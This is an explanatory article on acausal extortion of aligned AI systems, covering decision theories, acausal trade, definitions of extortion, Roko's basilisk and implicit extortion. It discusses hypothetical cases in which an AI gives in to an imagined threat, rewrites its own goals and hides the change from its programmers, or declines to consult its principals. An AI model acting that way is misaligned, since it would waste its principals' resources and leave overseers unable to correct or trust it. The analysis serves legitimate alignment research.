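# Acausal extortion of aligned AI systems

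## Aligned AI systems and decisions that others can predict

Acausal extortion is a hypothetical form of extortion in which the two parties never make contact. One agent concludes, by reasoning alone, that another agent somewhere would do harm unless it got its way, and gives in. The other agent acts only on its own reasoning about how the first would respond. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. It matters for advanced AI systems because they might model other agents unusually well, and other agents might be able to model them. It is most puzzling in the case of an AI with good motives, since one might expect those motives to protect it.

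### Principals and alignment

An AI system's principals are those it acts for, such as a user or the firm that runs it. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If an AI buys apples because it thinks its principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges, the AI is mistaken but still aligned. An aligned AI can also misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

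Christiano concedes that the definition is very imprecise. It is unclear what counts as a motive in an AI system, and "what the person wants" is even harder to define. Some broader definitions also require the AI to get things right. The narrow definition suits this subject because it separates what an AI wants from how it decides. Two AI systems could want the same things for the same people and still act differently if they used different rules to choose an action based on their beliefs and wants. These rules lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, but to different choices when somebody else has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction.

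### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a predictor forecast its choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has already left.

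| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet the agents who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty.

An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act whose effects are best. The predictor has already gone, so nothing the agent does now can fill or empty the box. The probability *p* that it gives to the box being full is therefore the same whichever act it chooses. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever *p* is. The predictor expected this, so the agent typically finds the box empty and leaves with $1,000.

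*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things are. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence, so it considers the box 99% likely to be full if it one-boxes and 99% likely to be empty if it two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough for this result, because the $1,000,000 that depends on the prediction is a thousand times the guaranteed $1,000.

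*Updateless decision-making* means choosing the policy that looked best before one observed anything, and then following it. A policy specifies an act for everything the agent might observe. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). LessWrong's *updateless decision theory*, a reference article on a forum about rationality and AI, describes an agent that behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make. Before the forecast, a policy of one-boxing is worth $990,000 and a policy of two-boxing $11,000, so the updateless agent takes one box.

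EDT and updateless decision-making agree about Newcomb's problem but differ in a case that Dai uses, known as counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads and the predictor asks for the money. CDT and EDT agents both refuse, because they now know they won't get the $10,000. The updateless agent pays, knowing it will lose $100, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing (half of $10,000, less half of $100).

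Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, functional decision theory, is closely related. Their agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would turn out best, counting every place where that procedure or an accurate model of it is at work, including the predictor's mind. Yudkowsky and Soares use a borrowed example to distinguish this from statistical correlation. In the example, smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. An EDT agent, on the simplest reading of the theory, gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An agent following functional decision theory smokes, because the lesion contains no model of its reasoning and so doesn't depend on its choice. The same agent one-boxes because the predictor does contain such a model.

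Philosophers still disagree about who is right about Newcomb's problem. Defenders of CDT hold that the set-up pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what an agent will do, not to how it reasons, and that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. Philosophers agree more about what to do beforehand. Wolfgang Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that someone who can bind themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* likewise allows that a follower of CDT may rationally cultivate a disposition to one-box, though it still calls the act itself irrational. This concession matters more for an AI than for a person, because an AI's designers may be able to choose how it makes decisions before anyone has modelled it. They could then prefer a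 one-boxer without giving up CDT themselves.

### Agents that cannot communicate

The predictor in Newcomb's problem wants nothing from the agent, but the same relation can hold between two agents who each have something at stake. The simplest case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program. The copies run in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with psychological twins instead of programs. Both twins get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the same payoffs as in the table above, with "the other copy cooperates" in place of "predictor expected one-boxing". David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

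A CDT agent defects. It cannot affect its copy's choice, so it treats that choice as fixed, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons identically, so both end up with $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its copy will cooperate too. An agent following functional decision theory also cooperates, but because both copies carry out the same reasoning and will reach the same conclusion, so it doesn't count outcomes in which they act differently as possible. An updateless agent cooperates too, since cooperating is the better policy for a program whose copy has the same policy.

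No signal has passed between the rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one calculator add 6288 and 1048 and display 7336 can be confident that the other will display the same answer for that sum, although neither affects the other. The calculators can differ in design as long as both add correctly. Dai makes a similar point about software. Fixing the output of one program also fixes the output of every logically equivalent program, whether or not it is an exact copy, and has consequences for programs that match it on only some inputs.

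The agents also do not have to end up doing the same thing. Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "superrationality" for this kind of reasoning, imagined offering a billion dollars to each of twenty strangers who cannot talk to each other. A player receives the money only if no one else asks for it. A player who expects the other nineteen to reason the same way does best to ask with a probability of one in twenty. If all twenty do so, the chance that exactly one asks is about 38%. If they all definitely asked, or all definitely did not, nobody would receive anything.

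Agents with different designs and aims have no shared program to rely on, so each has to model the other. If agent A fully simulates agent B while B is simulating A, A's simulation must contain a simulation of A, which contains another of B, and the computation never finishes. The essay *Acausal normalcy* suggests that the agents can instead write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which can support one another without an infinite regress. One method uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a certain statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Suppose two agents know each other's programs, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that both will. A proof that both cooperate would then make it true that both cooperate. By the theorem, such a proof exists, and agents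 with enough computing power to find it will cooperate.

### Acausal trade

Two agents that have models of each other, rather than being copies, can in principle exchange favours without ever meeting. LessWrong's *acausal trade* defines this as a trade in which each agent benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may be unable to communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Civilisations so far apart that light from one can never reach the other would be in this position.

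Suppose two civilisations each control a region that is poor in what they want and rich in what the other wants. Each can turn its region into one unit of what it values or ten units of what the other values. Each gets one unit if both keep their regions for themselves, and ten if both give. If only one gives, it gets nothing and the other gets eleven. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, and a CDT agent keeps its region for itself. An agent that takes its own choice as a guide to the other's may give, but it has to allow for the chance that no partner exists or that the partner doesn't give. With these figures, giving is worthwhile if an agent that gives has more than a one in ten chance of receiving a gift, assuming that an agent that keeps its region receives none.

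Either side could try to cheat by planning to give and then backing out at the last moment, but a partner that predicts well enough will foresee this and withhold its own gift. This deterrent is weaker when the partner's predictions are less accurate.

Each side needs a good enough model of the other. If A can predict B but B knows nothing about A, B's behaviour cannot depend on what A does, so A has no reason to do B any favours. Each side also has to estimate how likely the other is to exist. LessWrong's article suggests that a superintelligent AI might infer that others exist, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal and so tends to arise. But the article also says that when goals are complex, an agent may be unable to conclude that any particular partner has a meaningful chance of existing. The agent would then have to spread its favours over many possible partners according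 to their probability. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that we can obtain "at least weak evidence" about what distant civilisations value, though the cooperation it proposes depends on knowing those values.

Each side must also care about what happens in the other's region. The ten units that A receives come into being in B's region, where A will never see them, so they are worth nothing to an agent that cares only about its own surroundings. Oesterheld makes the whole proposal conditional on this kind of concern. People already care about suffering in countries they will never visit, and about the suffering of the long dead. An aligned AI would take on its principals' concerns, so if they care what becomes of beings in a region that no signal can reach, the AI has something to gain and something to lose there.

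Trade of this sort remains a theoretical proposal, and neither party could check that the other had delivered. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists further work up to 2025 under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds". Its *Overview* of that work says the subject is not currently one of the center's research priorities. Threats, the harmful counterpart of such trade, would rely on the same mutual modelling and the same concern for distant places, but one party would threaten harm instead of offering a benefit.

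## What counts as acausal extortion

A threat between two people who can talk to each other has most of the elements of acausal extortion. Tobias Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a minimal example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

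| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Bob refuses and Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The first row is the *baseline*, which is what the threatener would have done had it made no demand. *Extortion* means making someone comply by threatening to harm them if they refuse, when the threatener would not otherwise want to harm them. Writers on this subject often say "blackmail" instead, although in everyday English that usually means a threat to reveal a secret.

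Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* states the conditions more exactly, and Alice's threat meets all of them. Compliance must be the best outcome for the threatener and worse for the target than the baseline. Carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than backing down would, and worse off than the baseline. It must also leave the target worse off than the baseline, and Armstrong uses this last condition to separate extortion from ordinary haggling. A buyer who threatens to walk away is also making a threat, but carrying it out only returns the seller to the baseline.

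### When a threat pays

Suppose that Alice always presses the button if Bob refuses, and let *p* be the probability that he pays. The threat gains her $1,000 with probability *p* and loses her $500 with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth making if

1000*p* > 500(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must exceed one third. More generally, a threatener who would gain *g* from compliance and lose *c* by carrying out the threat needs *p* to exceed *c*/(*g* + *c*).

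Bob's $10,000 isn't part of this condition and matters only because he is more likely to pay when he has more to lose. If he thinks Alice will press the button with probability *q* after a refusal, he expects to lose $10,000 × *q* by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so paying looks cheaper to him when *q* is above one tenth.

Retaliation would make the threat less attractive. Baumann imagines that Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at some cost to himself. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her a total of $2,500. *p* must then exceed 2,500/3,500, or about 71%. Baumann does not count Bob's response as extortion, because Bob harms Alice only if she has harmed him first.

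These calculations assume that Alice keeps her word. But once Bob has refused, she can no longer get the $1,000, and pressing the button would only lose her $500. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in 1959, describes this as a general feature of threats. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the threatener has to make it plausible enough to work. Alice might not have to do much to convince Bob, since a one in ten chance that she will press the button is enough to make him consider paying.

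### The same threat without contact

Now suppose that the target is an AI that acts for its principals. The threatener is a *distant agent*, meaning one that the AI can reason about but that cannot exchange signals with it, or may not exist at all. The distant agent wants the AI to spend 10 units of the AI's resources on the distant agent's aims. It can inflict 50 units of harm on what the principals value, but loses 5 units by doing so. For example, if the principals care about suffering wherever it occurs, the distant agent could create suffering in its own region. For simplicity, assume that the distant agent gains as much from the 10 units as the principals lose.

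| | Distant agent | Principals |
|---|---|---|
| Distant agent makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| AI complies | +10 | −10 |
| AI refuses and distant agent does the harm | −5 | −50 |
| AI refuses and distant agent does nothing | 0 | 0 |

These outcomes satisfy Armstrong's conditions. Like Alice, the distant agent would gain twice what it risks, so its threshold is the same: 10*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3.

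*Acausal extortion* is extortion in which mutual modelling replaces contact. Alice told Bob what she wanted and could then see whether the money arrived, but the distant agent can do neither. Instead, the AI works out what the distant agent wants and concludes that the agent would harm the AI's principals if it expected the AI to refuse. The distant agent works out whether the AI would reach this conclusion and give in, and acts on the answer. As with acausal trade, each side needs a reasonably good model of the other.

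The simplest way to supply one of these models is to give the target a copy of the threatener's program. *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong reference article, describes an earlier agent who knows exactly how a later agent's program works. The later agent will do things she likes if she has left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. She knows this before the later agent exists, so nobody needs to send her a demand. In *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a question on the same forum, the agents simulate each other. The arguments and proofs that *Acausal normalcy* proposes as a basis for agreement could in principle also reveal a threat, without full simulation.

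Unlike Alice, the AI might never think of the threat, so *p* must also account for that possibility. Suppose the AI infers the threat with probability *r* and, if it does, complies with probability *s*. If the distant agent punishes every AI that does not comply, the product *rs* must exceed one third. With *r* at one half, *s* would have to exceed two thirds. If the distant agent can tell which AIs inferred the threat and punishes only those that then refused, it uses no resources on AIs that never thought of it, and *s* need only exceed one third.

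### Threats and hard bargains

Whether a demand is extortion depends on the baseline, which is something that did not happen. Without the first row of their table, Alice and Bob seem to be bargaining over a payment that would leave both better off than if Alice pressed the button.

Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, looked for a way to tell threats from offers without using a baseline, so that he could design decision procedures that resist blackmail but can still negotiate. Oscar Cunningham, a commenter, replied with two deals that have the same arithmetic. In one, the owner of an object values it at £9 and a buyer values it at £1,000, so a sale creates £991 to divide. In the other, someone holds letters that incriminate both himself and another person, and destroying them creates a gain to divide, equal to what secrecy is worth to the two of them together. Cunningham thought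 the second deal seemed more like blackmail because its obvious natural outcome is that the holder destroys the letters and asks for nothing. Armstrong admitted in the same discussion that he was having great trouble defining blackmail without a status quo.

Philosophers have had the same difficulty defining coercion. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) traces most modern accounts to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. These accounts typically compare the target's situation after the demand with a baseline (Anderson, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*). Nozick recognised that what normally happens and what morally ought to happen can give different baselines. In one of his cases, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes not to beat him tomorrow if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens to the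 slave, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him.

In a reverse case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, a drug dealer threatens to stop selling to an addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone. The dealer normally sells the drugs, but morally he ought not to. Nozick judged each proposal against whichever course of events the target prefers, the normal one or the morally required one, which makes both proposals threats. Critics objected to giving the target's preference this role, and it does need some limit. Shoppers would prefer free goods, but a shopkeeper who charges for them is not threatening anyone. Michael Gorr, whose account the encyclopedia discusses, deals with this by leaving out preferences about what the other person omits to do.

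A moral baseline is less useful for acausal extortion, because the AI needs to predict how a threatener would behave towards an agent that refuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test based on this kind of prediction in the discussion of Armstrong's definitions. If publishing the letters would leave the holder worse off, he would not publish them in a world where the target ignored such threats. His threat is therefore blackmail, even if he demands only an evening's conversation.

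Changing the running example shows why this matters. Suppose the distant agent already operates a factory for its own purposes, and the factory causes the 50 units of harm as a by-product. The distant agent would lose 5 units by closing the factory, and would close it in return for 10. The AI still has to choose between giving up 10 units and letting its principals lose 50. But the harm is now part of the baseline, so the deal is a trade, because it would leave both sides better off than if they had never dealt with each other. An AI that refused it on principle would leave its principals 40 units worse off, since they would lose 50 units to avoid giving up 10.

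In practice the baseline can be hard to determine. Armstrong imagines a photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells the pictures to them at a high price. If he set out to catch them, this is clearly blackmail. If they wandered into a picture of somebody else, he might say he is charging a fee to suppress it. He might spend his time where such couples meet because it brings in extra money. Or he might go there with no such plan, but still be in business only because photographers who work elsewhere have gone bankrupt.

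If the distant agent built the factory only because it expected AIs to pay to have it closed, the demand is extortion, since the agent would not otherwise have wanted the harm. The comparison therefore has to begin before the threatener starts preparing its demand. A factory is harder to classify if its current owner never thought about such payments, but it survived because earlier owners received them. No one chose the harm to get paid, yet it would not have continued without the payments.

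Harsh terms do not by themselves amount to extortion. In Armstrong's example, the owner of a bauble that can save a civilisation from certain destruction commits to rejecting any price below 99.9% of everything the civilisation has. Under one definition, in *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, extortion occurs when another agent's decision leaves the target with two options that are both worse than the default. The bauble case doesn't meet this definition, because the default is destruction and paying would leave the civilisation with something. Yudkowsky treated the case as a dispute about how to divide the gains from a trade. He allowed that it might turn out to be the same problem as blackmail under a full theory, since in both cases one side can exploit the other by committing first.

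People often rely on shared norms to settle the baseline, and they can still disagree. In Armstrong's account of the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' baseline was that Cuba would have no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets' was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. An AI and a distant agent have no common history, so the AI would have to infer the baseline from its model of what the distant agent wants. A mistake could lead it to reject a good trade or to pay an extortionist.

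### Roko's basilisk

The best-known argument about acausal extortion concerns threats against people. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko wrote about a future superintelligent AI that would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for human goals extended in a way that allows for moral progress. *Roko's basilisk* quotes the original passage and describes what followed.

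Roko reasoned that such an AI would want people to create it as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or future) but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. Anyone who foresaw the punishment would have a reason to donate. Roko thought the AI would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they could model the AI better. The argument is called Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put a person in danger.

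Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons in this way. He meant his post as a criticism of Yudkowsky's ideas about AI, not as an appeal for money. Yudkowsky responded with an angry comment, deleted the post and banned the topic from LessWrong for several years. LessWrong's users had generally rejected the argument, objecting that once the AI existed it would gain nothing by punishing people for past decisions. But the ban attracted attention, and outside websites took it as evidence that the users believed the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had worried that some unknown variant might work.

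In Roko's scenario, the threatener is a benevolent AI that does not exist yet, and its targets are the people who could help to create it. In the running example, the threatener is a distant agent that need not be benevolent, and it wants resources from an AI that already exists. Roko's AI might be able to find out from records who had donated, so only the people would have to rely on a model of the other party. In the running example, the AI and the distant agent can't observe each other, so both have to rely on models.

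One common reassurance is also weaker when the target is an AI rather than a person. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post for readers frightened by such ideas, the LessWrong user Raemon argues that people cannot simulate a future AI in enough detail to make a specific conditional deal with it, and that vaguely imagining one does not count. A commenter agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried" about what would happen once AI is developed, whether aligned or not, because this argument would no longer apply. The limits of human minds may be a good reason for people not to fear Roko's basilisk, but they would not reassure an AI that could model other agents well.

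### Implicit extortion

A threatener can also extort a target without sending a message. It harms the target each time the target fails to do what it wants, until the target learns to associate refusal with bad results. Paul Christiano calls this *implicit extortion*. He was mainly concerned with reinforcement learning, a training method that leads AI systems to favour actions that have earned them high rewards.

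In his example, a manipulator demands $100 each round and has to spend $500 to cause the target $150 of trouble. By the condition derived above, this is profitable only if the target pays more than five times in six. A system that has learned to pay might still refuse one time in ten, because it occasionally experiments with other actions. Over ten rounds, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500, for a profit of $400. The target learns that paying costs $100 and refusing costs $150, so it keeps paying.

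Implicit extortion can work on a target that does not know the manipulator exists. For example, a company might stop changing its product because customers always seem to get angry afterwards, without realising that a rival is organising the complaints. Acausal extortion could happen just once, and it works only on a target that has thought about the threatener, so an AI that was unable to model other agents would be immune to it. Such an AI could still learn to give in to implicit extortion. A policy of refusing extortionists does not protect an AI against implicit extortion that it fails to recognise.

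Acausal extortion also differs from trying to make an AI believe it is in a simulation, because that belief could change the AI's behaviour without any demand. It differs from Pascal's mugging because the mugger, a stranger who makes an improbable claim to control enormous stakes, delivers his demand in person.

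## Why having the right values does not by itself protect an AI

An aligned AI would not want to hand its principals' resources to a distant agent, but it might do so to spare them something worse. The argument that good values do not prevent this has five premises:

1. The AI models distant agents.
2. Some of these agents care what happens in the AI's region, and could harm something its principals value.
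3. How these agents act depends on how they expect the AI to respond.
4. The AI's decision procedure leads it to give in.
5. Giving in costs the principals dearly.

If all five premises are true, an AI could do its principals great harm while trying to do what they want. None of the premises requires the AI to have a bad motive.

### A threat that ends in a change of goals

Yudkowsky gives an example in *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment. An AI models a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It concludes that the maximiser will do something very bad unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals so that it too wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and hides the change from its programmers.

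The AI gives in because of its values, and afterwards it no longer holds them. Because it has hidden the change, its programmers don't know there is anything to correct. The demand also suits a threatener that cannot observe the AI, since one act of compliance determines everything the AI does from then on.

Such a large demand needs a very large threat. Suppose the AI's future work is worth 100 units to its principals, and a region full of paperclips is worth nothing to them. An AI that simply compares the two outcomes will give in only if it expects the harm from refusing to exceed 100 units. Yudkowsky does not specify the "very bad thing", but people regard some outcomes as much worse than losing everything, so a threat of that size is conceivable.

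The same entry lists other dangers of modelling distant superintelligences. A hostile one might escape from the AI's simulation of it, or the AI might create and mistreat sentient beings while modelling their civilisation. A distant agent might also simulate many copies of the AI, so that the AI concludes it is probably in a simulation that the distant agent controls. For this attack to work, the AI must reason about what causes its sensory inputs. It must also think it likely that distant superintelligences care about its region and take account of logical links between their choices and its model of them. Finally, its goals must depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, as they would if it aimed to do what the programmers behind its inputs wanted. Because the attack works on the AI's beliefs, the AI could obey the distant agent while thinking that it was serving its programmers.

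### Testing the premises

*The AI models distant agents.* Yudkowsky knows of no task that would require an AI to think about distant superintelligences, unless the AI is what he calls a Sovereign, which acts autonomously on a very large scale. But an advanced AI might start thinking about them unprompted, for instance by asking why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. A passing thought would not be enough for extortion, which requires a specific demand and a specific penalty.

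One commenter on the entry was not worried about an AI simulating a hostile superintelligence. The commenter argued that an AI with that much computing power would surely also think about how to think, and that developers will need it to judge its own robustness correctly in any case. This applies to extortion too, since an AI that knew it was liable to give in might stop before it had worked out the details. One reply was that this might fail if developers built an AI that deliberately used only a fraction of its abilities, because it could then be modelling a mind without that restraint. Yudkowsky suggests designing the first advanced AI so that it does not think about aliens at all, but this defence has its own difficulties.

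*Distant agents have the motive, the means and the foresight.* Premises 2 and 3 are about agents that may not exist, and there are serious doubts that any real agent satisfies both. But an AI only has to believe the two premises to give in. If it wrongly concludes that a distant agent is threatening it and gives in, its principals still lose the 10 units of the running example. Whether the premises are true matters more if the AI refuses, because an imaginary threatener cannot do the 50 units of harm.

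The AI must also believe that the harm depends on its answer and that the distant agent would carry out the threat. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that credibility is much easier to achieve in acausal settings, because agents that can follow one another's reasoning cannot bluff. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests the opposite, because a threatener that can only do the harm long after the dispute is over can't prove its resolve by doing some of it now. A distant agent can't give an AI such a demonstration, so its credibility depends on whether the AI's model of it is detailed enough to reveal a commitment. Even a perfect model would not settle who gives way. If two agents can simulate each other perfectly, Baumann writes, the threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat, or the target might foresee that the threatener is committed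 and give in. He finds neither result obviously right.

*The AI gives in.* Kokotajlo describes agents that choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten others when they expect it to work, and they respond to incentives even if somebody created those incentives to exploit them. In the running example, such an AI pays if it thinks that refusing carries more than a one in five chance of the 50-unit loss. Caring more about its principals gives it a stronger reason to pay, because it then gives more weight to that loss.

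Concern for reputation usually limits this tendency. Even a pure consequentialist will refuse to give a school bully its lunch money if paying would invite much more bullying. Kokotajlo thinks this concern might restrain advanced AI systems less, partly because the threats could be more devastating. An AI might also not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who would exploit any weakness.

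But an AI can judge the policy of paying extortionists instead of judging each payment separately. According to Christiano's *Implicit extortion*, paying typically has the best consequences once an extortionist has committed itself, but having a policy of paying extortionists is "a bad mistake". Premise 4 therefore depends on whether the AI's decision procedure evaluates the act or the policy, which good values do not determine.

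*Giving in can leave the principals worse off.* If the distant agent would have made no threat against an AI that refuses, the principals lose 10 units only because their AI is the kind that gives in. They might still approve of giving in if someone asked them when the AI faced the threat, because losing 10 units is better than losing 50.

The AI may also face more than one such demand. Baumann notes that someone who gives in to a demand for $10,000 may lose far more than that, because others learn that threats work. Distant agents that could model the AI well enough would know that it gives in, without having to learn of an earlier case. Ten demands of 10 units would then use up the 100 units that its future work was worth. Baumann also considers rival extortionists who outbid each other with ever larger threats. The target could not satisfy them all, so some would probably carry out their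 threats. He doubts that such auctions would work very well, since refusing every threat becomes more attractive as the number of threats grows.

Christiano does not regard implicit extortion as a threat to humanity's survival. It wastes resources, but every agent can practise it, so he expected it to leave the balance of influence between agents roughly unchanged. A commenter objected that influence might shift towards unaligned AI systems if they could plan further ahead than aligned ones. Christiano still saw no sign of a big effect, but agreed to weaken the claim. His argument is even weaker for acausal extortion, because an AI with humane values has more to fear from threats of suffering and might be unwilling to make any itself, so the losses might not be shared evenly. And if distant agents carried out their threats, the suffering would be real whether or not anyone had gained influence.

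If the five premises were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%. They are probably not independent, since an agent powerful enough to do serious harm would probably also be good at predicting others. These arguments do not provide a better estimate, and they provide little basis for estimating how much an AI would lose.

### How good values give a threatener leverage

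A threat of suffering has no force against an AI that is indifferent to suffering. Someone could coerce a paperclip maximiser by threatening to destroy paperclips, but only paperclips that would otherwise have existed. An AI that shares ordinary human concerns is easier to threaten, because a distant agent could create suffering that would not otherwise have existed, in amounts limited only by the agent's resources.

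In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He considers developers who align an AI with *V*, an exact representation of what humans value, but are not certain that the AI is immune to extortion. The most effective threat against that AI is to bring about the outcome that *V* ranks lowest, so by giving it exactly the right values, its developers have given others a reason to cause that outcome.

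His remedy is for early AI systems to do limited tasks without ever representing human values in full. For example, the people who label an AI's training examples could give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". The AI would then have no special aversion to fates worse than death, so a threatener could not exploit one. Two readers raised objections. One doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, since valuing something mostly means preferring it to something else. The other pointed out that if such an AI ever had to choose between killing everyone and something worse, it would not care which it brought about. This is a real drawback, because the AI becomes harder to threaten only by ceasing to share some of its principals' values.

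A threatener could also exploit an AI's uncertainty about values by appealing to a moral view that the AI mostly rejects. Suppose an AI gives 10% credence to a view on which the threatened suffering is as bad as losing 1,000 units, and 90% to a view on which it is only as bad as losing 5. If the AI averages the two views by credence, refusing a threat that is certain to be carried out has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 5 = 104.5 units. The AI therefore gives up the 10 units demanded, even though it thinks that refusing is probably right. If it knew that the less likely view was false, it could refuse and use the 10 units to do enough good to outweigh the harm. The calculation assumes that the AI can measure both views in the same units, which is disputed.

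An AI's vulnerability to extortion also depends on who else shares its values. Baumann expects extortionists to choose the target they think is most vulnerable. If many powerful agents care about the same thing, they may all retaliate against anyone who harms it. A value that few others hold lacks this protection. He sees this as a weak argument for spreading one's values, though he thinks doing so would also give extortionists more reason to target those values.

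Kokotajlo takes the worry about leverage furthest. He imagines that people build an AI that shares their values and it gets into fights with other value systems "across the multiverse". In that case, he writes, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead." A paperclip maximiser would probably kill everyone, but nobody would have a reason to create suffering to influence it. It would be the better choice only if threateners carried out their threats on such a scale that the result was worse than human extinction. Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and does not claim that this outcome is likely, only that the stakes justify much more thought. He also worries that an AI committed to punishing every bully, rather than giving in, could end up in a ruinous conflict.

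### Three designs compared

The first case is the AI in the running example. Its principals have impartial values, under which suffering counts equally wherever it happens, so the AI counts all the harm that a distant agent does as a loss.

An AI whose principals care only about their own region is much less vulnerable. The distant agent cannot reach that region, and nothing it does elsewhere matters to them. Many people care about distant suffering, but less than about suffering nearby. The table shows what a distant agent would need to threaten in such cases. It assumes, as in the running example, that the distant agent wants 10 units and gives up 1 unit for every 10 units of harm it causes. It also assumes that the AI is certain the threat is genuine and simply compares its losses.

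| Weight the principals give to harm in the distant region | Harm above which the AI prefers to pay | What that harm would cost the distant agent | Chance of compliance above which the threat is worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 units | 1 unit | 9% |
| 20% | 50 units | 5 units | 33% |
| 2% | 500 units | 50 units | 83% |

Partial concern therefore gives partial protection, because the distant agent has to risk more to make the AI take notice. But developers are not free to choose the bottom row, because if the principals care about distant suffering, an AI that ignored it would be less aligned with them. It would also miss any gains from acausal trade, which depend on the same concern. Even complete indifference to other regions might leave the AI vulnerable, since an AI that suspected it was inside a distant agent's simulation could conclude that the agent controlled the AI's own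 surroundings.

The last design is an AI that follows instructions and asks before it acts. It need not itself care what happens to distant beings. If it thought of a threat, it would report this to its principals and wait for instructions. A demand like the one in Yudkowsky's example, which includes hiding the change from the programmers, would fail unless the AI broke its rule of asking first.

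An aligned AI may be more vulnerable to extortion if it can choose whether to consult its principals. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano describes an aligned AI that decides whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is, how sure it is of the answer and how annoying the question would be. He accepts that it may misjudge when to interrupt. If this AI believed that the distant agent would do the harm as soon as the AI told anyone, it might decide that its principals would prefer not to be asked. An AI that had to ask in every such case could not make that exception.

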